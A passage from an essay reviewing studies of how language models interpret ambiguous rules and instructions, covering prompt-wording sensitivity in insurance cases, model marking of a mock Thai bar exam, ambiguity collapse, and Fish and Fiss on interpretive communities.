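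The researchers' own results contain examples of the problem. In one analysis, they searched for small sets of strategies that made Qwen2.5's answers vary as much as possible. For the rule on existential risks, one such set had an average entropy of 0.54 bits, while all 12 strategies together had 0.28 bits in a different sample of conversations. Adding strategies after the first four often lowered the entropy.

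Much disagreement remained when all five models were restricted to the same strategy, so they evidently applied it in different ways. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that naming a strategy makes all interpreters behave alike.

This matters for developers who want to state how their documents should be read. The principles in the experiment gave the judges no such guidance, and the researchers point out that the principles also lack anything like the records of debate that courts use to learn what a legislature meant. A developer could add a reading instruction, but a list of approved canons might not make a model more predictable. A single strategy would be more promising if the developer tests it on each rule, because the strategy that helped most with one rule could make results slightly worse on another.

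### Rewriting the rule

A developer can also reword the rule instead of changing how the model reads it. He et al. had a small model propose new wordings and kept those that made Qwen2.5's verdicts more consistent across the 12 strategies. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version required it not to "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 bits.

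The revision may have worked because nobody could say that a pancake recipe promotes torture, whereas a literal reader could say that it breaks the original rule by not opposing torture. The researchers acknowledge that the revised rule also no longer requires a model to speak against torture when the subject comes up.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule still has the meaning its writer intended. One method of revision turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. It is easy to tell whether a response contains a song, so readers with different strategies should seldom disagree about it. But when seven people rated whether the revision kept the original meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, the average was −0.86. The researchers tested the revised rules on only one model, so it's unclear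 whether five different models would interpret them the same way.

### Answers that change with the form of the question

The insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone can predict a model's reading. The counts of covered losses given earlier came from a plain yes-or-no question, but the researchers also asked about each of the 138 cases in eight other ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or offered the verdicts as options A and B. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement such as "John is not covered by the insurance". The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a consistent reader should reach the same verdict in all nine versions. Across the 15 models, this happened in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and case.

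Some models' bias toward "yes" or "no" probably explains part of this. A model that always said "yes" and always picked option A would be counted as answering "covered" in five of the nine forms and "not covered" in the other four, whatever the case. The smallest post-trained Llama model split 5–4 in 129 of the 138 cases, as the no-stable-strategy hypothesis predicts.

Larger models did better, as the table shows for the post-trained Llama models and GPT-4. The last column gives the share of variation in human verdicts that each model's probabilities explained, in whichever form worked best for that model.

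| Model | Cases with the same verdict in at least 7 of 9 forms | Best fit to human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 0 of 138 | 1% |
| Llama-3B | 15 of 138 | 6% |
| Llama-8B | 93 of 138 | 20% |
| Llama-70B | 80 of 138 | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 125 of 138 | 60% |

GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all nine forms in only five cases, but on at least seven forms in 91% of cases. Consistency alone proves little, since Llama-8B changed its verdicts less often than Llama-70B but said that no loss was covered when asked the plain question.

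Some of the forms were also much harder than others. The model's answer to the plain question went against its own majority verdict in 9% of the 2,070 combinations, compared with 61% when it was asked "do you disagree" with the statement that John is covered. People might also stumble if asked whether they disagree that John is not covered, but Purushothama and colleagues had no human answers to the nine forms. Awkward questions explain only part of the inconsistency, because even without the four forms that most often went against the majority, the models gave a unanimous verdict in only a third of cases.

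In a court, this instability would let a party try different wordings until the model gave the desired answer. Pruss and Allen, who write about judges' use of language models, argue that relying on models to find ordinary meaning highlights discretionary decisions rather than removing them. Choosing what to ask the model is one such decision. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law review article, also criticizes giving models interpretive work that judges normally do. It concludes that supporters of this practice need "something more" but cannot yet plausibly say what it is.

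Purushothama and colleagues credit Grimmelmann and colleagues with separating two objections to judges using models to find the ordinary meaning of words. Models may give inconsistent answers, and even consistent answers may fail to measure how people understand the words. A judge has to worry about both. For someone who only wants to predict what a model will do, inconsistency is the serious problem, because a model that reliably departs from ordinary usage is still predictable. In one insurance case, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water damage from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the loss, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". That would make GPT-4 a poor guide to ordinary meaning, but anyone who had tested it on similar cases might have predicted its answer.

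The main reply to the charge that models are inconsistent is that the inconsistency shrinks as models improve. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question is framed, though they still sometimes give implausible verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was relatively consistent across changes in wording but still did not match human judgments well. If this holds for other recent models, it is becoming more feasible to predict how a model will read an instruction, but intuition about how people would read it is not becoming a much better guide.

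Intuition gives a starting point for predicting how a model will read an instruction. In Martínez's study of words from decided US cases, which Purushothama and colleagues also describe, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the items. Someone who guessed that the model would read each item as most laypeople do would have been wrong about one time in five. That error rate may be acceptable for a restaurant recommendation, but it is too high for an assistant that can delete files or send money.

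### Testing one instruction

Suppose a shop owner lets an assistant use the shop's email account and tells it, "Do not email anyone who has unsubscribed." A customer who unsubscribed last year has just ordered a lamp, and her address has no house number. The assistant can email her to ask for the number, or it can leave the order unfinished.

To predict what the assistant will do, the owner can begin by listing the readings that lead to different actions. Read literally, the instruction forbids every email to this customer. But its purpose is probably to stop only advertising, since that is what people usually unsubscribe from, and on that reading the assistant may write about the lamp. The assistant might also ask the owner what to do, which the owner should count separately because it isn't a reading of the instruction.

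A few trial runs can reveal a reading that the writer of an instruction overlooked because it seemed unnatural. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a study in which panels of five models with different personas estimated risks. One question asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks. The background sheet said that victims pay in 30% of attacks and that the payment is then $550,000. Read literally, the question includes attacks in which nobody pays, so the average is about $165,000. The nine human experts instead estimated the ransom when victims do pay, and their median was $550,000. In each of two panels, four of the five models gave estimates closer to the lower figure, but none did so after the researchers reworded the question to remove the ambiguity. Every GPT-5.1 panelist's written reasoning had mentioned the inconsistency.

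The owner can then ask which communities hold each reading. People who run mailing software may keep one list of blocked addresses and apply it to every message, which is the literal reading. Lawyers who advise on advertising probably distinguish advertisements from messages about an order. These are guesses that the owner would have to confirm with members of each group, but even unconfirmed they can help the owner choose which settings to try.

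To run the test, the owner can put the same instruction in a settings file for mailing software, a handout on advertising law and an ordinary chat message. Only the kind of text should change, as with Fish's blackboard, so the owner should keep the customer and her order the same and avoid telling the assistant which method of reading to use.

Within each setting, the owner should also try several wordings with the same meaning, such as "Don't email unsubscribed customers" and "Nobody who has unsubscribed should get an email from you". "Don't send newsletters to unsubscribed customers" would not be a fair variant, because it expresses only one of the possible readings. Researchers can make this mistake too. Choi had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found considerable sensitivity to wording, but Purushothama and colleagues note that some of the paraphrases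 changed the text substantially.

Giving the assistant the task and seeing whether it sends the email is a better test than asking how it would interpret the instruction. Schneider and Anastasopoulos distinguish between learning patterns of usage and being able to describe them when asked, and a model could do the first without the second. If asking is the only practical test, the owner should ask both a positive and a negative version of the question. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this method to measure how ambiguous a policy is. It has a model play many different raters, asks each one both versions of the question about a case, and then combines the answers. A rater that says "yes" to both gives one vote to each side, so its bias toward "yes" isn't mistaken for an interpretation.

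The test should use the same model and the same amount of reasoning as the real task. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* uses a model without reasoning, partly because reasoning tends to collapse the spread of answers among the simulated raters. A test without reasoning might make an assistant that does reason look less predictable than it is. Each version also needs many runs, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (as summarized by Purushothama and colleagues) found that models could give different answers to a legal question when the prompt was identical.

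The following results are invented, with five wordings in each setting and 100 runs of each wording. For simplicity, the assistant never asks the owner.

| Setting | Runs in which the assistant emails the customer | Lowest and highest wording | How often the best single guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handout on advertising law | 84% | 79% and 88% | 84% |
| Settings file | 22% | 17% and 27% | 78% |
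| Chat message | 52% | 31% and 70% | 52% |

The share of emails changes by 62 points between the handout and the settings file, while rewording the instruction within either one changes it by about ten. The repertoire hypothesis predicts this pattern, and in those two contexts the owner could predict the assistant's behaviour fairly well without testing every sentence.

In the chat message, wording matters much more. Chance typically moves the result for one wording by about five points, so it can hardly explain a 39-point gap. The average of 52% is of little use because it describes a mixture of wordings, and the owner will send only one. If the owner plans to use the wording that led to an email in 70% of runs, the best guess, an email, is right 70% of the time. A small edit to that wording would require a new test.

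The owner could also write "Do not send advertising to anyone who has unsubscribed, but you may email them about their orders", and repeat the test. The new wording should settle the case of the missing house number. The owner would then need to try cases it leaves open, such as an order confirmation with a discount code at the bottom.

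## Whose reading prevails when competent readers disagree

Someone who writes an ambiguous instruction can usually reword it, but an examiner marking a bar exam has to apply a regulation that other people wrote. Equally qualified examiners may fill its gaps differently, and a model that marks the papers instead may favour one examiner's reading over another's. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model markers on a mock version of Thailand's bar exam.

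### Two readings of one exam answer

The three examiners, A, B and C, had trained with the Thai Bar Council and marked its exams before. They wrote three essay questions and an official answer to each. Eight models and 42 students and legal practitioners then answered the questions. All three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays, five on each question, using the official answers and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

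Under the regulation, an essay with the right conclusion gets 0–1 out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if it is somewhat acceptable, 5–6 if acceptable, 7–8 if good and 9–10 if very good. The regulation has no rule for an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law.

This gap mattered in a question about an electrical goods company whose shareholders had replaced its directors. The company had registered the change, but the government gazette had not yet published it when two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The official answer is that the company must pay, because under Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code a company can't use its directors' lack of authority to avoid a debt to a seller who acted in good faith.

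One candidate also concluded that the company must pay. The candidate argued that outsiders could not be expected to know about an unpublished change and that buying refrigerators was part of the company's business, so the law protected the seller. The essay never mentions Section 1023/1. Examiner A treated the omission as decisive and gave the essay 1. B considered the section "implicit but not named" and gave it 7, while C gave it 8. The table shows this essay and two others on which the examiners split the same way.

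| Essay | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator essay above | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Another candidate | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Another candidate | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

General severity doesn't explain A's marks. On the other 12 essays, A's average was 5.5, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C.

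Most of the models marked more like B and C than like A. On the three disputed essays, 22 of the 26 averaged at least 5, three averaged between 3 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. No model consistently gave A's marks. But the lowest mark that B or C gave was 6, and only 16 of the 22 models averaged between 6 and 8. A mark near the majority's also doesn't always come from the majority's reading. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro rated the reasoning in the refrigerator essay "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners chose. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 7.83, apparently because it gave high marks to any essay with the right conclusion, however poor the reasoning.

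Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings consistent with the regulation, but A's mark of 1 is harder to defend than they suggest. The regulation requires examiners to mark each issue in a question separately. The official answer gives 5 points for the refrigerators and 5 for whether a contract signed by the new directors bound the company. Section 1023/1 is relevant only to the refrigerator issue. An examiner who found the reasoning on that issue unusable but the rest good would give about 4 in total, and A's published comment doesn't criticize the rest. On the second essay in the table, A objected that the candidate had reached the right conclusion by the wrong route, not that a citation was missing. So A's low marks may not all come from one reading of the regulation.

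### Why the models might have converged

Agreement between two of three examiners is weak evidence of what Thai examiners in general think. If 60% of all examiners shared A's reading, a panel of three would still split two to one against it 29% of the time. The three essays also answer the same question, so they show the same disagreement three times. The study gives good reason to ask why so many models were lenient about the missing section, but it is weak evidence that they were lenient because most examiners are.

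The lenient reading may be the more natural one, since "unusable" is a strong word for reasoning that correctly explains why the seller deserves protection. Researchers could test this by giving the regulation and the essays to law teachers from several other countries. If most of them also gave around 7, the models' lenient scores would need no special explanation.

Shared training is another possibility, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far models repeat one another's mistakes. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from their most common label. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

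n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 votes. With correlations in that range, the 26 models in the Thai study would be worth between two and four votes.

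Kohli's results also count against the idea that models favor majority readings simply because they are the majority's. On 51 of 1,000 pairs, all nine models gave an answer that differed from the most common human answer. If the models' errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. Models can therefore agree on a reading that most people reject.

Post-training could also make models more lenient. Raters may well prefer feedback that gives credit for partly correct work, and training on ratings can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly fixed habit. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show whether base models would have split as the examiners did. Models from the same developer can also differ in their readings, since GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, both from OpenAI, were near opposite ends of the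 range.

The official answer in the prompt is a less likely cause. Examiner B, the more lenient marker, wrote the one for this question, but named Section 1023/1 in it as the exception that settles the matter, which should favour A's reading if anything. When the researchers withheld the official answers, agreement among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro across all 15 essays fell from an alpha of 0.77 to 0.47. This drop doesn't show whether the models' marks moved toward A's.

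All 26 models received the same instruction, to mark as an expert grader of the Thai bar exam. Under the repertoire hypothesis, a model could also have learned A's way of marking but use it only when the context calls for it. Including essays that A had marked in the prompt would test this, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose doing so in future work. The study shows which reading the models use by default, but not whether they can use the other.

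### Choosing a model judge by its agreement with a panel

Developers often need a model to mark other models' answers, and they usually choose the one that agrees best with a panel of people. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this procedure favours the majority's reading from the start. If two of three examiners are lenient, a strict model will agree less with the panel than a lenient one, and the developer will reject it.

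The examiners' average marks for the disputed essays were 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. A model that copied B's marks would miss these averages by 1.6 points per essay, and one that copied A's would miss by 3.7. A model that gave every essay a 5 would miss by only 0.2. Selecting a model by its distance from the average can thus reward a compromise that no examiner would have given.

Using a majority vote as the standard avoids a compromise between readings but discards the minority reading. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that individual models generally agreed more with human majority-vote labels than with individual human coders. Switching to the majority vote raised alpha, a measure of agreement, by 0.08 on average, although the texts and the models' answers stayed the same. The paper warns that majority voting may override defensible minority interpretations.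 Tests that pool all annotators can also hide a model's disagreement with a particular group.

This selection effect doesn't explain why the 26 models converged, because the researchers didn't choose them for their agreement with the examiners. But through this effect, later users of model judges could make the lenient reading more dominant, even if that reading became common for an unrelated reason. To prevent this, a developer could identify the disputed cases first and report how well each candidate model matches each reading.

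### Situations that nobody can settle from the evidence

The examiners at least had a regulation and an official answer. People also ask models to interpret events where neither exists. In one example from *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a woman laughs at everything her date says, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. She might be shy or uninterested, and nothing in the account shows which.

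Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 such prompts, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies, and friendships with unclear boundaries. Half were in the first person, and half described someone else's situation. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. A response counted as preserving uncertainty only if it acknowledged that the question was open, didn't settle on one interpretation and gave no advice that assumed one.

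The paper reports that only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) met this standard, but its more detailed figures imply that at most three did. All 24 of Gemini's responses and 23 of GPT-4o's contained advice that assumed an interpretation, and 22 of Claude's favoured one despite cautious wording. Either feature disqualifies a response. One researcher coded the responses, and the paper reports no check of whether another person would have coded them the same way.

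The standard is also strict about advice. When a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned toward one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. The researchers counted the recommendation as settling the matter, although talking to the friend makes sense under either explanation. They had no human answers for comparison, and many friends would also offer a guess if asked "What does that tell you?" about a date.

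GPT-4o most often developed the user's own suspicion into a fuller story, Gemini always gave advice, and Claude hedged the most. A caption in the paper describes different models giving conflicting but confident interpretations, but Yuan and colleagues didn't count how often the models contradicted one another about the same situation. Two models could both fail to preserve uncertainty and still agree about what the woman meant.

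Models may also commit to one reading because the question seems to require it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models about court opinions and dissents and allowed "hard to say" as an answer. Models were less certain about questions on which the three human annotators agreed less. Most disagreements between models and people seemed to arise because a model was reluctant to commit, not because it reached the opposite reading. When a prompt allows for uncertainty, then, models can give some indication of which questions are disputed.

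### What a single reading replaces

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that something can be lost even when a model's reading is reasonable. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model chooses one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation through which people would normally settle the meaning. Their example is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes-or-no answer hides this, and nobody has to discuss what the rule should cover.

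When models do the interpreting, the people who would have done it lose practice at weighing interpretations, and the power to decide passes from people who must justify their decisions, such as judges, to companies that build and deploy models. Users can also lose sight of other possible readings. If a manager asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant, it might rank the applicants by experience without mentioning that "qualified" could also refer to leadership or working well with colleagues. The manager may then mistake a value judgment for a fact.

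Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe losses that build up across a society. An early interpretation can become hard to change once other documents and datasets rely on it. If all models interpret a term the same way, its other meanings may gradually disappear from use. Fixing a term's meaning can also break up an alliance, since people with different grievances may unite behind a slogan only because nobody has defined it.

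Institutions and individuals resolve ambiguities all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when language models do it. A few models answer an enormous number of questions, users tend to treat the answers as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. The researchers also note that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and they consider ambiguity collapse a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they describe.

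Their argument is mainly conceptual, and many of its examples show that a harm could happen rather than how often it does. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) provides some direct evidence that model judges reject legitimate alternatives. The judges rejected 25–29% of valid riddle answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. A school that marked essays with such a judge would penalize some students for original but valid answers.

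The argument also changes what the Thai result means. He et al. treated disagreement among models applying the same principle mainly as a problem to reduce. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that the disagreement shows where reasonable people differ, and that agreement among the models could be worse because it would hide those differences. Someone who saw only the 26 models' marks would have little reason to suspect that a trained examiner had given the refrigerator essay a 1.

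This also limits one of the remedies they discuss, in which a platform has a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to people whenever the verdicts differ. The method finds cases where the model's verdict changes with the wording, but it would miss cases where the verdict stays the same and people disagree. How often this happens probably depends on the task. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27% of the cases where two model judges disagreed, and in only about 3% of the others. Disagreement between models was a useful warning there, but it would be less useful for a dispute like the one over the missing section.

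### The case for one consistent reading

Passing the mock exam usually takes 15 of 30 points. A candidate with 4 points on each of the other two questions would fail with A's mark of 1 and pass with B's mark of 7. Two candidates who wrote the same essay should not have different careers because different examiners marked it. Applying one reading consistently would prevent this, even if the rejected reading was equally good, and would let future candidates learn what examiners expect.

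There are also practical reasons to settle on one reading. Omar and colleagues note that training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so the judgment that matters for that purpose is the one annotators share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that supporters of using models in legal interpretation argue that models could approximate how most people read a text, leave judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary, and make the work cheaper. An assistant that preserved every ambiguity would also be nearly useless, since even a request for a short summary leaves open how short.

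These are good reasons to settle a question, but they don't show which reading should win or who should choose it. Institutions have ways to be consistent without pretending everyone agrees. In the main round of the mock exam, one examiner marked all 50 answers to a given question, so those answers were all held to the same standard. Courts follow precedents, but the losing side can often appeal, and a judge can decide a case narrowly to leave a wider question open.

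The Bar Council could similarly add a sentence to its regulation about missing citations. Either reading would work, and models could apply whichever one the council chose. If the council adopted model marking but didn't add the sentence, the lenient reading would probably become the rule without anyone having chosen it.

### Four sources of dominance

A reading can dominate a model's answers for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test.

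| Source | Why the reading prevails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of text | The training text contains more examples of it | Train base models on different proportions of each community's writing |
| Fit with the prompt | The prompt resembles texts in which that reading is common | Keep the case the same and change the setting |
| Raters' majority | Most raters preferred answers that used it | Train the same base model on ratings from different groups |
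| Developer's choice | The developer's guidelines, principles or hidden instructions favour it | Change those documents and keep everything else the same |

Fit with the prompt is the easiest source to identify, because any user can change a prompt. For instance, ChatGPT agreed more with a subreddit's moderators when the prompt named the subreddit, although the comments stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues found that the narrator may also have an effect, though their responses are too few to be more than suggestive. The models developed a student's suspicion of a teacher into a fuller story in 4 of 9 responses when students described their own trouble, and in none of the 9 responses to third-person accounts. The Thai study can't measure the prompt's effect, because its models all had the same role and instructions.

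Outsiders can sometimes see a developer's choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering divisive questions. The searches show whose views influenced the answers, though not whether xAI intended this. In the Thai study, the 22 lenient models came from nine developers, so one company's decision can't explain the result, though several companies could have similar guidelines.

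The volume of text and the raters' majority are much harder to tell apart in a finished assistant, since both can produce the same reading in every setting. Comparing the assistant with its base model would help. If the base model already favours the lenient reading, ratings can't be the only source of that preference. If the preference appears only after post-training, either the raters or the developer's guidelines could be responsible. Telling those two apart would require the developer's records, because raters work under the guidelines.

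The refrigerator essay would suit such a comparison. A researcher could give a base model a document containing the question, the regulation, the official answer and the essay, and have it continue with an examiner's report. If many runs produced some marks near 1 and others near 7, that would suggest that pretraining had supplied both readings and that post-training had suppressed A's. If almost all the marks were near 7, the lenient reading would already have been dominant in pretraining, perhaps because most writing about marking gives credit for partly correct work, or because the reading is natural enough that most writers would have reached it independently.

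## Whether matching a community's readings makes a model a member

A model that marked the refrigerator essay exactly as examiners B and C did would not become a Thai bar examiner, because nobody would have appointed it. But a student becomes a literary critic without being appointed, by gradually learning to read as critics do. Whether a model can belong to an interpretive community depends on whether the examiner or the critic is the better comparison. Fish and the legal scholar Owen Fiss had a similar disagreement about judges in the early 1980s.

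### What makes a judge a member

In "Objectivity and Interpretation" (1982), Fiss tried to show that judges can't decide cases however they like, even when a legal text is vague. Mautner (2007), in *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation" and "Judging as a Practice"*, explains that Fiss's argument rests on "disciplining rules", the professional norms that constrain a judge's decisions. The interpretive community consists of the people who accept those norms as authoritative, and a judge who follows the norms decides impersonally.

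Fiss also thought that lawyers were unusual in having someone to settle their disputes. Literary critics who disagree about Milton have no court to decide between them. In a passage that the legal scholar Sanford Levinson quotes, Fiss points to legal procedures, such as a ruling by the highest court, which can end a disagreement that might otherwise split the community.

In Fiss's view, a member in good standing can still misread the law. His examples are two US Supreme Court decisions, *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed racial segregation, and *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which forbade it in public schools. He thought both decisions might be objective, and so legitimate uses of judicial power, but that only *Brown* was correct.

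Fish answered in *Fish v. Fiss* (1984) that a disciplining rule is one more text, which a judge has to interpret before following it, so it can't constrain anyone who hasn't already learned how to apply it. He imagines a basketball coach training a beginner who can dribble and shoot but has never played in a real game. The coach tells him, "Take only good shots", and explains that a good shot is one from close to the basket with no opponent in the way. In the last seconds of a game, with his team a point behind, the beginner gets the ball in a crowd of opponents and holds on to it because he doesn't have a good shot. The coach then adds that he should shoot anyway when time is running out. In the next game he does, and misses, while a teammate stands unguarded under the basket.

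The coach could keep adding exceptions forever and the rule would still be incomplete. Eventually the player will stop needing them, but only because he has learned to see the game as players do.

Fish's *Dennis Martinez and the Uses of Theory* (1987) makes the same point with a real baseball pitcher. A reporter asked Martinez what advice his manager had just given him, and Martinez said it was to throw strikes and keep the other team off the bases. "What else could he say?" he added. Someone who can pitch doesn't need this advice, and it wouldn't help anyone who can't. Fish then imagines a teammate telling Martinez that there is a man on first base, which Martinez obviously knows. To a trained player, those words imply new positions for the fielders and new choices for the batter and the batters still to come.

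Fish and Fiss were closer than this exchange suggests. Mautner points out that Fiss, too, thought judges absorb professional norms so deeply that they sometimes decide almost by instinct. But Fiss also insisted that judges sometimes stop to weigh possible interpretations, and Mautner thinks Fish neglected this. Fish's argument about rules leaves much of Fiss's point about authority intact. A judge may have to interpret the ruling that reverses her decision, but the reversal takes effect even if she misunderstands it.

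### A trained reader without an office

In Fish's account, membership depends on training, which seems to favour counting models as members. He doesn't think people acquire a skill by applying a formula. The batting coach Charlie Lau had theories that seemed to turn mediocre hitters into good ones, but Fish suggests the hitters learned by trial and error, as they tried to match an example such as Ted Williams's swing. Pretraining is also trial and error on examples.

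However, the model's examples are written text, and Fish separates playing baseball from explaining it. A television announcer may know more about the rules than the players do, but skill at explaining the game doesn't make anyone a better player. Fish draws the same distinction between judging and explaining judging, although judges do both. A model trained on court opinions may therefore have learned how judges justify decisions without learning how they reach them, which fits Posner's explanation of GPT-4o's formalism. On Fish's account, GPT-4o would be a better candidate for membership among people who write about law than among judges. Models could more easily qualify as members among literary critics, because much of what critics do is writing.

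Fish sometimes sets a stricter condition for membership. He writes that no formal statement can convey what players know to people "who haven't come to know it in the same way". Taken literally, this would exclude every model, because none has sat in a classroom or a courtroom. He also told Parker that members have "consciousnesses" specific to their community, and nobody has established that any model is conscious. Trained dispositions are enough for membership only on a generous reading of Fish.

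Fiss's account excludes current models more clearly. In *The Law Regained*, Fiss (1989) writes that judges get their right to decide from procedural norms that govern their office and limit their power. Courts must also hear people with a grievance and justify their decisions in public. When GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal, it held no office, no real party was waiting for the result, and no higher court could reverse its decision.

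An institution could supply some of what is missing. The wiring forum could have a model apply its rule "Be civil", require it to publish its reasons, and let posters appeal to the moderators. The model's readings would then have official force. But if it decided badly, members would complain to the moderators who had installed it, so it would be more natural to say that the moderators hold the office and use the model for part of their work.

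### Five possible criteria

Based on the two accounts, a researcher could check whether a model matches the community's readings, extends them to new cases, changes when the practice changes, responds to members' correction, or has a stake in the community's purposes.

Matching a community's readings is the easiest sign of membership to measure, but it is also the weakest evidence. The small networks that Kim and colleagues trained predicted moderators' decisions well, but nobody would call those networks moderators. Members also don't always agree with one another. Mautner describes a group of Orthodox Jews who asked an Israeli court to stop a television station from broadcasting their interview on the Sabbath. One judge could in good faith give priority to freedom of speech, and another to freedom of religion. If a typical judge agrees with the majority in 80% of such cases and a model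 agrees in 95%, the model isn't more of a member than the judge. Its higher agreement may even be a sign that it reaches its verdicts differently.

A reader who has only memorized old decisions can't extend them to new cases. Models have had some success with new cases, as the newly written ones about house rules showed. But Fish's basketball beginner also copes with new situations until the last seconds of the game. New cases are most informative when a simple summary of the practice gives the wrong answer. In the wiring forum, the summary might be that blunt safety warnings are allowed. A researcher could write an accurate, blunt warning and add that the same person has posted it under everything a certain beginner has written for a week. Moderators would probably remove it as harassment. If a model given the same information also removed it, the model would have learned more than the summary.

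Practices also change. A lawyer who trained in 1950 learned to read the Equal Protection Clause in light of *Plessy*, and had to read it differently after *Brown*. A model trained only on text from before 1954 would keep the older reading until someone retrained it or put the new ruling in the prompt. But a lawyer who emigrated in 1953 and never heard of *Brown* would also keep the older reading, and it would be strange to conclude that he had never been a member. Keeping up with a practice seems necessary to remain a member, but not to become one.

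Some people also help change a community's readings. Fiss recalls that judges in the civil rights era heard what protesters were saying at lunch counters and in the streets, and knew they had to re-examine their earlier statements. A model that receives the new ruling can follow it, but that is different from arguing for the change.

Correction matters most on Fiss's account. Suppose a new moderator removes the reply about burning the house down, and a colleague tells her that the forum tolerates such warnings. The other moderators would expect her to restore the reply and leave the next such warning up. They would also expect her to ignore the same advice from a user she banned last week. Annotators and developers correct models too, during post-training, but they usually have no connection with the forum.

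A researcher could test whether a model accepts corrections only from people with standing in the community. The model would receive an identically worded correction from a senior moderator in some runs and from a banned user in others, and would then judge a new case. A member should read the new case differently only after the moderator's correction. A model that changed its reading after a correction from either person would be compliant without being answerable to the community. Even a model that passed would normally lose the correction when the conversation ended, unless someone stored it.

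A model has no stake in a community's purposes, but that may not exclude it from membership. The forum's moderators want beginners to stay and lose something if they leave. Fish describes practitioners as using whatever helps them reach the goal of their practice, but a model is trained to predict text and earn high ratings, not to keep beginners on a forum. Many human members are indifferent too, and an examiner who follows the regulation without caring about its purpose is still an examiner. It is more plausible that a community needs some members who care about its purposes than that every member must, because if nobody cared, nobody would notice when a reading had stopped serving those purposes. A community could therefore include indifferent members, human or not, but could not consist entirely of them.

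### The objection from intention

Almost all the experiments on models measure matching or extension, which can show at most that a model has learned a community's way of reading. Some philosophers would deny even that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. If they are right, a model that outputs "The guide dog does not break the rule" has said nothing about the dog or the rule, so it can hardly have given a reading.

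In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, a woman called Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret her sentence in a way that makes it true, so her intention helps to settle what "bat" means here. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and a speaker has to pick out the conventions of one. Sita need not be able to describe her intention, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

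They argue that models don't meet even this modest requirement. Software first splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. The list for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model is then trained to predict tokens, so if it had any implicit intention, it would be to predict the next one.

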